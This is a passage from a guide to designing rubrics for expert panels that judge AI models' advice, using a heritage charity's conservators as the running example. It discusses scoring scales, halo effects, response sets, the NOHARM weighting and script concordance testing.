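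A vague criterion can be useful. Participants in Szymanski and colleagues' study sometimes left a criterion broad on purpose, to mark a point that people would need to discuss. For the charity, "Shows respect for the age of the building" might be one of these. It would be a poor basis for a numerical rating but a good prompt for a written comment.

### One score or several

A single overall score is quick to give and lets reviewers weigh the qualities as they would in practice. But a 2 for dangerous advice looks the same as a 2 for a sound answer that nobody could follow. Separate criteria distinguish the two, if reviewers judge each criterion separately. Heidari, Ghanbari and Abbasi (2022), in *Raters’ perceptions of rating scales criteria*, asked nine experienced markers to think aloud as they scored student essays on both kinds of scale. Even with the single scale, some markers turned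 to its component descriptions to validate their judgement, so the two methods are more alike in use than they appear.

The charity can ask reviewers to score each criterion first and then give an overall score, so that the overall score doesn't influence the others. If an answer has high scores on all four criteria and a low overall score, the reviewer probably cares about something that the rubric omits. Each extra criterion also makes reviewing take longer.

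General criteria such as "accuracy" apply to all 40 questions and make scores comparable between them, but reviewers must work out what accuracy requires of an answer about soot or about mortar. Question-specific criteria state this. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of long research reports, compared ratings from five model judges given no criteria, general dimensions, or general dimensions plus guidance that experts had written for the particular task. Agreement among the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.46 with no criteria, 0.32 with general dimensions and 0.55 with the expert guidance. General criteria alone may therefore give raters more things to interpret differently. This may apply less to practitioners than to model judges, because practitioners share training that could fill in what a general criterion leaves unsaid.

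A sensible compromise is to keep the four general criteria and add two or three lines of guidance per question. For the soot question, the guidance could list the cleaning methods all six conservators accept. For the damp wall, it could list the questions a good answer would include. For the worn figure, it should describe what each school would look for without indicating which recommendation deserves the higher score. Otherwise, whoever writes the guidance would settle the dispute before the panel meets.

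### Totals and minimum requirements

If the charity averages the four criteria, the result is a compensatory score, in which strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. Suppose one answer recommends sandblasting soft limestone, which would destroy the surface, but is clearly written, fully referenced and within the word limit. It scores 1 for accuracy and 5 on the other three criteria, an average of 4. A sound answer that scores 4 on all four criteria has the same average.

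The charity can prevent this with a minimum requirement that no other score can offset, such as failing any answer that would cause irreversible damage. The form should ask about this in a separate yes/no question, because people and models easily slip back into trading one quality against another. Zhang and colleagues describe a judge that had to choose between two responses to a request for a screenplay about a real American football quarterback. One response used an invented quarterback and the other wasn't a screenplay, so both failed an essential requirement. But the judge counted the items each response satisfied and chose the one that met four out of five.

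Minimum requirements have risks too. If there are several, a large share of answers may fail at least one, and the scores then barely help to show which model is better. One harsh or mistaken reviewer can also cause a good answer to fail, so the charity must decide in advance what happens when only one of the six reports irreversible damage. Outvoting that reviewer would be unwise if they are the only mortar specialist. The charity can instead ask them to name the damage and the others to respond, which takes a few minutes.

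A minimum requirement should also cover only what both schools regard as unacceptable. If the charity classed recarving worn stone as irreversible damage in its rubric, it would be writing SPAB's position into the scoring, and every restorer's preferred answer would fail. It helps to report failures and average scores separately, so that readers who would set a different minimum can see the effect.

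### The halo effect

Separate criteria are of little use if one impression of an answer drives a reviewer's scores on all of them. This is called the halo effect. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, a paper on practical medical exams, gives the example of an examiner whose opinion of a student's communication influences the marks for unrelated skills. A conservator who dislikes an answer's recommendation to recarve may give it low marks for clarity, even though the explanation is easy to follow.

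Halo is hard to detect because good answers tend to be good in several ways. In *Variability and dimensionality of students’ and supervisors’ mini-CEX scores*, supervisors rated medical students in six areas. All six scores rose and fell together, even for areas as different as counselling and organisation, and a statistical analysis reduced them to a single factor. Supervisors may have based all six scores on one overall impression, or capable students may do well in most areas.

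A simple first check is the spread of each reviewer's scores within an answer. *Beyond reliability*, a study of people who rated simulated performances, used this spread to test whether raters could spot good behaviour in a poor performance and bad behaviour in a good one. If a conservator gives 4, 4, 4, 4 to one answer and 2, 2, 2, 2 to the next, there is reason to ask why.

The second check removes the answer's general quality by subtracting the panel's average score on each criterion from the reviewer's score. Suppose the panel's averages for an answer are 3 for accuracy, 4 for explanation, 2 for verifiability and 4 for instruction adherence, and one reviewer gives 5, 5, 4 and 5. The differences are +2, +1, +2 and +1. If this reviewer scores above the panel on every answer, they are simply lenient. If they score above it on all four criteria for some answers and below it on all four for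 others, the differences move together, which is the pattern halo produces. This isn't proof of halo, since the reviewer may sincerely find an answer better in every respect.

In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, human raters' scores for different traits of the same essays correlated at 0.54 to 0.74. After this adjustment, the leftover correlations were 0.00 to 0.26. When the researchers analysed the same human raters jointly with model judges, however, the leftover correlations were 0.36 to 0.59. Because the figure depends so heavily on the method, the charity can't take a threshold for "too much halo" from another study and can only compare its own reviewers with one another.

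Planted answers give clearer evidence. The organiser takes a sound answer and removes only its references. This should lower its verifiability scores but not its accuracy scores. If both fall, the missing references have influenced the reviewers' judgement of the facts. The two versions must go to different reviewers, because anyone who saw both would notice the trick.

Good anchors help but don't solve the problem. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a 2026 review, cites a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters using scales with behavioural anchors agreed with one another, but their scores still showed halo and leniency. The review also cites evidence that the order of the criteria affects halo. The charity could therefore give its reviewers the criteria in different orders, so that accuracy isn't always rated first. Rating all the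 answers on one criterion before starting the next would separate the judgements further, but it would mean reading 80 answers four times.

### Yes/no, five points or a choice between two

A yes/no judgement works best when it concerns a single condition, such as "The answer asks how the wall is built." Zhang and colleagues required every check in their rubrics to cover exactly one constraint, so that evaluators could verify each one independently. They concede that this favours what people can verify over nuance. A question such as "Is the explanation clear?" has no natural cutoff between yes and no, so one reviewer may pass a borderline answer that another fails.

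Five-point scales record degree, but people use the points differently. *Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in which 15 clinicians rated 250 question-and-answer pairs on ten criteria with four-point scales. Pairs of clinicians gave exactly the same score 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, depending on the type of material. When the researchers merged the scores into broader categories, agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%.

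Merging categories can only raise the rate of agreement, so this rise doesn't show that fewer points are better. Two people who guess at random match 25% of the time with four scores and 50% of the time with two. The rise does suggest that many of the clinicians' disagreements were about degree. An organiser who collects five-point scores keeps the information about degree that yes-or-no ratings lose, and can still merge the scores later.

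In a pairwise choice, the reviewer sees two models' answers to the same question and says which is better. This largely removes the effect of reviewers' severity, since a harsh reviewer and a lenient one can both prefer the same answer. It can also reveal differences too small to move a score from 3 to 4. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional office work, uses pairwise choices. For two models and 40 questions, the charity would need only 40 choices from each reviewer. Five models would make ten possible pairs per question, so each reviewer would have to make 400 choices to cover them all.

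A preference is only relative, so Model A could win all 40 comparisons with harmful advice if Model B's is worse. The form also needs an option for a tie. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, two answers about drinking water met every item on the checklist, but the judge had to pick one and based its verdict on a quality that wasn't in the rubric.

For the charity, the best combination is probably a yes/no question about irreversible damage, five-point scores on the four criteria, and then a pairwise choice. Seeing the two answers side by side affects how reviewers judge each one, so they should finish the separate scores first.

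### How forced choice distorts ratings

All of these formats usually require one rating per item. A reviewer who thinks either 3 or 4 would be fair has to choose, and the form doesn't record that both seemed fair. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this method forced choice. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the published and retitled version of their paper on missing gold labels, they analyse how it affects the data. Their alternative is a response set, in which the reviewer marks every rating they consider reasonable.

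In their model, a reviewer first arrives at a response set and then, if the form requires a single rating, picks one from the set. The forced-choice translation matrix gives the probability that the reviewer will pick each rating from each possible set. Two people with identical response sets can therefore give different answers because they break ties differently.

Suppose 100 conservators rate whether an answer is acceptable. Thirty think only "acceptable" is a reasonable rating, 30 think only "not acceptable" is, and 40 think either is. Conservators are cautious, so when they have to pick one, 30 of those 40 choose "not acceptable" and 10 choose "acceptable". The forced-choice result is 40% for "acceptable", although 70% of the conservators think that rating is reasonable.

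The charity now wants a model judge that rates as the conservators do, and it runs two candidates many times on the same answer. Judge X has the same response sets as the conservators, but when both ratings are reasonable it tends to give the more favourable one. Judge Y's response sets never include both ratings.

| | Conservators | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "acceptable" is reasonable | 30% | 30% | 40% |
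| Only "not acceptable" is reasonable | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Either is reasonable | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Ties resolved as "acceptable" | 25% | 75% | none to resolve |
| Forced choice: "acceptable" | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Response set includes "acceptable" | 70% | 70% | 40% |

On forced-choice ratings, Judge Y matches the conservators perfectly and Judge X is off by 20 percentage points, so the usual validation would select Judge Y. If the charity then used the judge to remove answers that fewer than half of conservators would find acceptable, Judge Y would wrongly remove this answer and Judge X would keep it. Collecting more forced-choice ratings wouldn't help, because a result of 40% fits the conservators' actual views and Judge Y's equally well, along with many other combinations.

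Guerdan and colleagues tested the problem on 11 existing rating tasks, with nine commercial models as judges. They used the judges' ratings to decide which outputs to suppress and to estimate how common a property such as toxicity is. Judges chosen by the standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets, though in some tasks both methods picked the same judge.

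The existing datasets contained only forced-choice human ratings, so the researchers simulated the human response sets. They varied the chance that a person who chose the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. In the invented case, that chance is 30 out of 60, or 50%. For the model judges, which could give both kinds of rating, the estimated chance ranged from 10% to 53% on one task about fluent writing. The human figures are unknown, and the tasks concerned matters such as fluency and factual consistency, not professional advice. The 31% is therefore good evidence that forced choice can badly mislead an evaluator, but it can't be used to estimate how far forced choice would mislead a heritage charity.

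Guerdan and colleagues first recommend that the organiser state in the rubric how to resolve ties, or add a clearly defined "maybe". The charity could write, "If you hesitate between two scores, give the lower one", and give the model judge the same instruction. Where the organiser can't remove the ambiguity, they recommend response sets. These take reviewers more effort, but in the simulations it worked nearly as well to collect both kinds of rating for only 100 items and use them to estimate the translation matrix for the rest. The estimate assumes that people break ties in much the same way throughout a task, which may not hold if conservators are more cautious about stone than about paint.

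Response sets would also help the charity with questions that don't involve a judge model. If one conservator marks 2 and 3 as reasonable for an answer and another marks 3 and 4, both accept a 3, though a forced choice might have recorded a 2 and a 4. For the answer that recommends recarving the figure, a conservative repairer might mark only 1 and 2, and a restorer only 4 and 5. No score is acceptable to both, and better anchors are unlikely to produce one.

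## Judging accuracy without a reference answer

The charity's rubric defines accuracy as whether the technical content and the recommendation are right. Without an answer key, two conservators who agree completely about an answer may still score it differently because they take "right" to mean different things.

### Four meanings of "accurate"

An answer can be accurate in any of these senses:

- factual truth: each factual claim in it is true;
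- defensibility: the advice falls within the range that competent practitioners would defend;
- typicality: the advice matches what most practitioners would do;
- effectiveness: the advice works when somebody follows it.

Suppose Model A answers the question about the exposed tower. It recommends renewing the joints with the lime mortar the owner asked about and predicts that they will last thirty winters. It also says that British surveying and heritage bodies agreed in 2012 on how to assess moisture in old walls. The correct year is 2022, so the answer fails on factual truth. All six conservators say that a competent colleague could recommend this mortar, so the advice is defensible. Four of them would have chosen a different one, so it isn't typical. Thirty years later the joints are still sound, so the advice was effective.

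If the form has only one box for accuracy, one conservator may mark the answer down for the date and another for the choice of mortar, while a third gives it a 5. The charity could instead put three questions on the form: "Is any factual claim false?", "Would you accept this advice from a competent colleague?" and "Would you have given it yourself?" The five-point accuracy score can then cover only how well a practitioner could defend the recommendation, since nobody can rate its effectiveness yet.

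Researchers often measure typicality and call the result accuracy or concordance. *St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus-Based Clinical Decision Validation* compared three models with the votes of an international panel of breast cancer specialists. DeepSeek-V3, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro each agreed with the panel on 60 to 63% of 139 questions. Their other answers weren't necessarily wrong. If a question splits the specialists 55 to 45, a model that sides with the minority gives advice that almost half of them would defend.

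Typicality is an even weaker guide on the hardest cases. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the urgency of a patient's condition. For the 20 most ambiguous cases, a physician reviewed the output of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The physician chose the same urgency level as GPT-5.4 in ten cases and the same level as the panel's median in only six. Yet the physician gave the model's description of what was uncertain at least 4 out of 5 in all 20 cases, including the ten in which they would have chosen a different level. *AcuityBench* concludes that the physician and the model usually saw the same clinical problem but set different thresholds between urgency levels. The figures come from one physician and from cases picked for their ambiguity, so they don't carry over to ordinary cases. They do show that a single verdict can hide agreement about the clinical problem, which is a reason to score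 the parts of an answer separately.

### Sorting the claims in an answer

Suppose Model B gives this advice about the worn medieval figure:

> SPAB opposes recarving. Left alone, the figure will lose its remaining detail within twenty years. A figure that visitors can recognise is worth more than the last traces of the medieval surface, so I recommend recarving it.

The statement about SPAB is a settled claim, because anyone can look up the society's position. The prediction about twenty years is a contested claim. It has a true answer, but conservators who know the stone could reasonably give different estimates. The comparison between a recognisable figure and a medieval surface is a value judgement, and no further fact about the stone would prove it right or wrong. The recommendation to recarve depends on both the prediction and the value judgement.

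Somebody should check a settled claim against a source instead of having the panel vote on it. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in Radiation Oncology* (2025), four experts looked for hallucinations, meaning invented or unfounded statements, in GPT-5's output for 60 cancer cases. Exactly one expert reported a hallucination in 24 cases, and nobody did in the other 36. The share of cases with a hallucination is therefore 40% if one report is enough and zero if it takes a majority. In each of the 24 cases, the lone expert may have caught something the other three missed or may have been mistaken, and counting votes can't show which. Looking up the statement often can, so reviewers should copy out the exact words they think are false.

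For a contested claim, reviewers can judge whether a competent person could defend the estimate and whether the answer is suitably unsure of it. Model B states as a certainty that the detail will disappear in twenty years. Reviewers should mark it down for that certainty, even if the prediction later proves correct.

Scoring a value judgement as true or false would only record which school the reviewer belongs to. Reviewers can still check whether the answer presents the judgement as a choice for the owner and explains what someone from the other school would recommend. Model B's answer mentions that SPAB objects but doesn't explain why, and it makes the choice for the owner.

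People may dispute the sorting itself, because they tend to regard their own school's principles as settled. The charity could ask one restorer and one conservative repairer to sort the claims separately, and treat any claim they sort differently as contested. Sorting every claim this way is slow, since the 80 answers would contain 1,200 claims if each had 15. It is more practical to sort only the claims that the recommendation depends on, which the reviewers already have to list for the verifiability criterion.

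The percentage of true claims is a poor overall score. Like an average of the four criteria, it can be high even when an answer combines 19 correct remarks about limestone with one instruction that would ruin the stone. It also doesn't account for omissions.

### Omissions

An answer about the damp living-room wall could contain no false statements but omit the question of what the wall is made of. Reviewers can score this omission using the question-specific guidance, which lists what a good answer would include.

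Scoring omissions can reverse a ranking. *IatroBench* (2026) gave six models separate scores for harm by commission, from what an answer recommends, and harm by omission, from what it leaves out. Higher scores are worse. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for commission and Mistral Large 0.61, so an evaluator who looked only at bad advice would consider GPT-5.2 much safer. But for omission, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 and Mistral Large 0.86. A noncommittal answer can avoid bad advice and still leave the patient without help. Claude Opus assigned the scores and was also one of the six models tested, so its omission score of 0.79, the lowest of the six, calls for some caution.

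If a score counts only omissions, a model can do well by mentioning everything. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by allenlimd, makes this objection to a 2026 study in *Science* whose most quoted result is a score of 89% for AI and 34% for physicians. The study's rubric added up points for 22 items and subtracted none for wrong or unnecessary tests, so a physician who ordered only the three tests that mattered couldn't score well. A fair score has to count both what is missing and what shouldn't be there, and distinguish trivial faults from dangerous ones.

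### How NOHARM turned physicians' judgements into scores

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues attempted all of this in *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026), a study led from Stanford and Harvard. They started with 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and changed enough details to protect the patients. Eight language models then suggested appropriate and inappropriate actions for each case, such as ordering a particular test or drug. The researchers merged duplicates, reducing 17,278 suggestions to 4,249.

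A panel of 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists, rated these actions. Three physicians rated each action without seeing one another's ratings, for a total of 12,747 ratings. The panel never had to read the tested models' answers. Its ratings became a scoring key, and a model judge now finds the listed actions in each new answer. The researchers can therefore test a new model without reconvening the physicians, but an action that isn't on the list earns neither credit nor penalty.

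The physicians used a scale from 1 to 9 that combines whether an action is appropriate with how much harm a mistake about it could do:

| Rating | Meaning | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Recommend; omitting it could cause severe harm | 24 |
| 8 | Recommend; omitting it could cause moderate harm | 8 |
| 7 | Recommend; omitting it could cause mild harm | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | one third |
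| 3 | Do not recommend; doing it could cause mild harm | 1 |
| 2 | Do not recommend; doing it could cause moderate harm | 8 |
| 1 | Do not recommend; doing it could cause severe harm | 24 |

Harm counted as severe only if all three physicians put it in that category. If they didn't, the action dropped to the category below.

The main score, F1, combines recall and precision, both calculated with these weights. Recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the answer includes, so omissions lower it. Precision is the share of the answer's recommendations that are appropriate, so bad advice lowers it. An action that the answer covers only partly, such as the right drug at a different dose, gets half credit. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (twice their product divided by their sum), so it is high only if both are high.

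The charity could score answers about the damp wall in the same way. Suppose three conservators agree on ratings for four actions: find out how the wall is built before choosing a remedy (9), lower the soil heaped against the outside (8), let the wall dry before redecorating (7), and coat the wall with waterproof paint (2). Model A's answer includes the last three actions but omits the first.

- Recall is (8 + 1) / (24 + 8 + 1), or 27%.
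- Precision is (8 + 1) / (8 + 1 + 8), or 53%.
- F1 is 0.36.

If every action had the same weight, both fractions would be two thirds and F1 would be 0.67. The low weighted score comes mostly from the missing question. If Model A had asked it and otherwise given the same advice, its score would have been 0.89.

A one-point change in one reviewer's rating can also change a model's score substantially. If one of the three conservators had rated the question about construction 8 instead of 9, the reviewers would not have agreed unanimously on severe harm. The weight would have fallen from 24 to 8, and Model A's score would have risen from 0.36 to 0.53 with no change to its answer. Wu and colleagues chose the unanimity rule because judgements of severe harm are noisy, and the rule protects a model from one overcautious reviewer. But it also lets two generalists overrule the only specialist who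 has seen the damage before. The charity's separate yes/no question about irreversible damage avoids this problem.

Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and picked one from a range in which small changes hardly affected the ranking of the models. Their weights count severe harm as 24 times as bad as mild harm, but nobody asked the physicians whether they agreed with that ratio. The method is a reasonable way to rank models, but it gives no reason to think that one severe error equals three moderate ones. If the charity uses weights, it should calculate the result with two or three different sets and say whether the same model wins each time.

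The scale also combines certainty and harm in one rating. A conservator who is certain that an action is right, but thinks leaving it out would do little harm, has to choose between a 9 for certainty and a 7 for harm. Separate ratings would avoid this problem but take longer.

Across 20 recent general-purpose models and four tools built for clinicians, answers had the potential for severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Any evaluator can add this comparison with little extra work, and it makes the harm scores easier to interpret. The percentages describe how answers compare with the list of actions for these cases. They don't measure how often real patients would come to harm,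 since a doctor who read the advice might add what it left out.

Some of the omissions may reflect the task more than the models. The model judge was strict and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the missing actions were advice to the patient or arrangements for follow-up. Wu and colleagues suggest that neither models nor doctors may treat these as part of replying to a colleague. If the charity intends to penalise answers that don't mention maintenance, it should ask about it in the question.

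The greatest limitation of this method for the charity is that it suits cases on which specialists mostly agree. Wu and colleagues kept a case only if all the specialists who reviewed it approved both the case and its recommended actions. The three ratings of an action fell within three adjacent points 95.5% of the time, but this percentage excludes actions classed as uncertain. If three restorers gave recarving the figure a rating of 8 and three conservative repairers gave it a 2, the average would be 5, which would class recarving as uncertain even though none of the six raters was uncertain.

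### Partial credit from a divided panel

Medical educators have a way of scoring answers that keeps some of the panel's disagreement. In a script concordance test, the examinee reads a short case and a possible diagnosis or treatment. They then receive a new piece of information and say how it changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the merit of the treatment, from −2 (much less) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more). Experienced practitioners answer the same questions individually, and their votes determine the credit for each option:

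> credit for an option = votes for that option ÷ votes for the most popular option

Suppose the charity recruits ten conservators for such a test. One question proposes that a damp patch comes from a leaking gutter, and the new information is that the patch grows after rain. Six conservators choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. An answer of +1 then earns 6/6, or 1 point, +2 earns 3/6, or 0.5, and 0 earns 1/6, or about 0.17. The other two options earn nothing. *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test*, a study with a panel of urologists, illustrates the method with the same split. The test score is the average credit over all the questions, multiplied by 100.

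Dividing by the number of votes for the most popular option makes every question worth up to one point, however divided the panel was. *Teaching emergency situations during a psychiatry residency programme* states this standard rule but then divides by the size of the panel, so an answer chosen by 15 of 18 psychiatrists earns 0.83 points. By that method, the best answer about the gutter would earn only 0.6, and questions on which practitioners disagree would count for less than those on which they agree.

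The standard rule can also give odd results, because scores depend on who happens to be on the panel. If five conservators would recarve the figure and five would leave it alone, both recommendations earn full credit, which seems fair. If the charity happened to recruit seven who would leave it alone and three who would recarve it, recarving would earn 0.43, even though the advice would be just as defensible. The score therefore reflects both how defensible a recommendation is and how common it is among the panelists.

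*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, a preprint from early 2025, applied the method to language models. Its 750 questions came from ten sets of tests from several countries, nine of them previously unreleased, which made it less likely that the models had seen the answers. GPT-4o scored highest of the four models tested, at 63.6%. The models matched or outscored medical students on several of the tests but fell short of senior trainees and fully qualified physicians. The journal version tested ten models. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%.

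o3's score of 67.8% is an average of partial credits, not the share of questions it got right. The models tested date from early 2025, several generations behind those in use at the end of 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. They chose the extreme options too often and failed to recognise when new information should change nothing.

That pattern depends on a five-point scale, which critics of script concordance testing have questioned. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of exams in German-speaking countries, reports Lineberry and colleagues' objection that five points invite misunderstandings, including among the panel, and that three would be better. In the gutter example, a three-point scale would merge +1 and +2. Nine conservators would then agree that the rain supports the diagnosis, and an examinee who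 had answered +2 would get full credit instead of half. Some of the models' lost marks may likewise have come from answering "much more likely" where most physicians answered "more likely". That is a smaller fault than getting the direction wrong, but the total score doesn't separate the two.

People can also earn credit without good reasoning. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, simulated an examinee who guessed at random on three published tests. The guesser scored about two standard deviations below the real examinees' average. An examinee could still choose the right option for a bad reason. To check for this, Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, had 209 medical students write down the reasoning behind each answer and compared it with the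 expert panel's. The charity can do the same with a model at almost no cost, although a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

There is also no agreed scoring formula. *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to writing such tests, says the best method is still debated, and Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores*, attribute the competing methods to different ideas of what the test measures. All of these methods still score answers against the panel's. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians, states that its scores reflect agreement with expert opinion, not with an external reference. A model that answers correctly will therefore lose marks where most of the profession shares a mistaken belief.

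The later benchmark *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025; since updated with newer models) adopted the question format but dropped the partial credit. It has 787 questions about 194 emergency-room cases. Each case continues over several questions, so the models have to revise their assessments as test results arrive. Two physicians answered the questions independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Partial credit needs a large panel, and the researchers judged that three specialists were as many as they could reasonably use.

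The two physicians chose exactly the same score 52.6% of the time. The key therefore depended on the third physician's decision for nearly half of the questions, and on those questions one of the first two would have lost marks against it. Seven of the eight models had a weighted kappa of 0.65 to 0.69 with the key, and the eighth, Phi-4, had 0.54. GPT-5.2, at 0.68, showed no advantage over the older o4-mini, at 0.69. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than those that don't.

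When Mehandru and colleagues gave the models the physicians' written reasons for each step, but no new clinical facts, every model's agreement rose, with GPT-5.2 reaching 0.80. They take this as a sign that the models had the medical knowledge but weighed the evidence differently. They acknowledge that the reasons also hinted at which diagnosis the physicians favoured, so part of the improvement may have come from the hint. These figures can't be compared with the percentages from the 750-question benchmark because the scoring is different.

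### Checking expert ratings against results

All these methods treat practitioners' opinions as the standard. Those opinions may be excellent evidence that advice is defensible, but experts can be wrong about whether it works. Research ideas are one of the few cases where we can see how wrong experts are, because other people can carry out the ideas within months.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) follows up an earlier study in which expert reviewers rated ideas for research on language models, some written by human researchers and others generated by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reviewers found the AI's ideas more novel and expected them to work better.

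For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. They chose their preferred topics, and Si and colleagues then randomly assigned each of them an idea on one of those topics, without revealing its source. The random assignment prevented the better researchers from picking the better ideas. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas had come from, rated the papers, with four or five reviewing each one.

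These are the average scores from 1 to 10, before and after the researchers carried out the ideas:

| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before the work began, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four criteria by statistically significant margins, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such large differences. Their scores also fell significantly more on all four. For effectiveness, the AI ideas lost 1.88 points and the human ideas lost 0.05 (p = 0.003 for the difference).

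The human ideas' lead afterwards was not significant on any criterion when Si and colleagues counted each idea once (p = 0.27 for effectiveness). When they counted each of the 181 reviews separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on effectiveness, excitement, soundness and overall quality, but not on novelty. The count by idea is more reliable, because five reviews of one disappointing project are mostly evidence about that project, not AI ideas in general. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their early advantage, but not that the human ideas were better.

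The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before seeing results, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." Afterwards, nearly all of them discussed how well the method had performed, and many noticed problems they could not have seen in the proposal, such as a missing comparison with existing methods or heavy use of computing power. The AI had also proposed some impressive but impractical experiments. In six projects, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, which reviewers then criticised. Leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusions.

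The reviewers got the human ideas' average effectiveness score about right, since it stayed at about 4.8, but they had almost no success at telling which human ideas would work. The correlation between an idea's effectiveness score before and after was only 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. For excitement, the correlation among AI ideas was −0.32, so the ideas that had excited reviewers most tended, if anything, to disappoint them most. With 19 and 24 ideas in the two groups, these correlations are imprecise, and a larger study might find a modest positive relationship.

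The ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the study is not a sound basis for judging the research ideas of current AI systems. Experts may also predict better in crafts where they see the results of their own work. A conservator who has returned to the same towers for twenty years has had feedback that a reviewer of research proposals rarely gets. The way the bias arose probably does carry over. Reviewers assumed that fluent, ambitious proposals would succeed before anyone had tested them, which favoured one source of ideas over the other. Panellists could overrate a language model's confident repair plan for the same reason.

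The charity should therefore label any rating of whether a repair will last as "expected" on its form, and report it separately from the other ratings. It could also test its panel's forecasts without waiting thirty years by collecting records of towers repaired in the 1990s, giving the conservators and both models only the information available at the time, and comparing their predictions with the condition of the joints today. It should draw the towers from a complete list of jobs, since people write more about repairs that failed, and leave out any whose outcome appears online, where the models might have read about it. If the conservators' predictions are no better than chance, their ratings of the mortar on the exposed tower should carry very little weight.

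## Explanation quality, verifiability and instruction adherence

Each of the charity's other three criteria combines several qualities, and reviewers agree much better on some of these than on others. The criteria look easier to judge than accuracy because most of the evidence for them is in the answer itself. For example, a conservator can see whether an answer gives a reason for choosing a mortar without knowing how long the mortar will last.

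### Explanation quality

The charity defined explanation quality as whether a reader could follow the reasons for the advice. A bad argument can be easy to follow, so the criterion should also cover whether the reasons support the advice, and whether the answer states what is uncertain and what another competent practitioner might recommend. A further quality is faithfulness, which means that the reasons given are the ones that led the model to its answer.

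Reviewers can start by looking for the parts of an explanation. Suppose Model A's answer about the exposed tower reads, "Use the lime mortar. Cement would trap water in the stone, and the stone beside your 1970s cement repair is already flaking." This answer contains a recommendation, a reason and evidence. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau et al., 2025) divides explanations in much the same way. It calls an explanation with only a choice and a reason a commentary. Evidence makes it a justification, and emotional appeals or signs of the writer's attitude make it an argument.

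Evaluators check whether an explanation's parts are present, then answer yes/no questions about their quality. A good commentary is grammatical, well worded, cohesive, concise, appropriate and coherent. A good justification also has plausible evidence, and a good argument makes the writer's position clear. Evaluators work up through these levels and stop at the first one the explanation fails.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues considered clarity as a quality but dropped it because every definition they found was too vague. They also require evaluators to establish the task, the audience and the purpose before they begin. The charity should do this too, since a sentence about hydraulic lime may be clear to a mason but meaningless to a homeowner. "Could the owner say what to do and why after one reading?" is a better question than "Is it clear?" Conservators may overestimate what owners understand,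 so it would be worth testing a few answers with real owners.

Two expert evaluators applied the rubric to 920 explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions, some written by people and some by language models. Their agreement was 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.878 on its parts and qualities. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues designed the agreement metric for their rubric, so these figures aren't comparable with kappa. Most of the explanations were justifications and few were bad, which makes agreement easier. The researchers also worried that the metric scored model evaluators too highly, because the models tended to call everything a justification. When they compared models with the human evaluators, this metric gave 0.841 and 0.86, but a second metric designed to correct the problem gave 0.476. The high human figures are therefore only weak evidence that two conservators would agree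 about repair advice.

The rubric also doesn't test whether an explanation is true, and Galvan-Sosa and colleagues say it doesn't directly assess the quality of the reasoning. They deliberately kept explanations of wrong answers. Models' bad commentaries usually weren't concise, whereas people's were more often incoherent. A panel that used this rubric alone might mark models down for wordiness and miss a faulty inference.

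Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, address the reasoning itself. They score an answer from 1 to 5 on many separate aspects, including these three (in paraphrase):

| | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Several unsupported inferences or contradictions | One or two questionable inferences that don't affect the main conclusion | Every inference is well supported and tied to the evidence |
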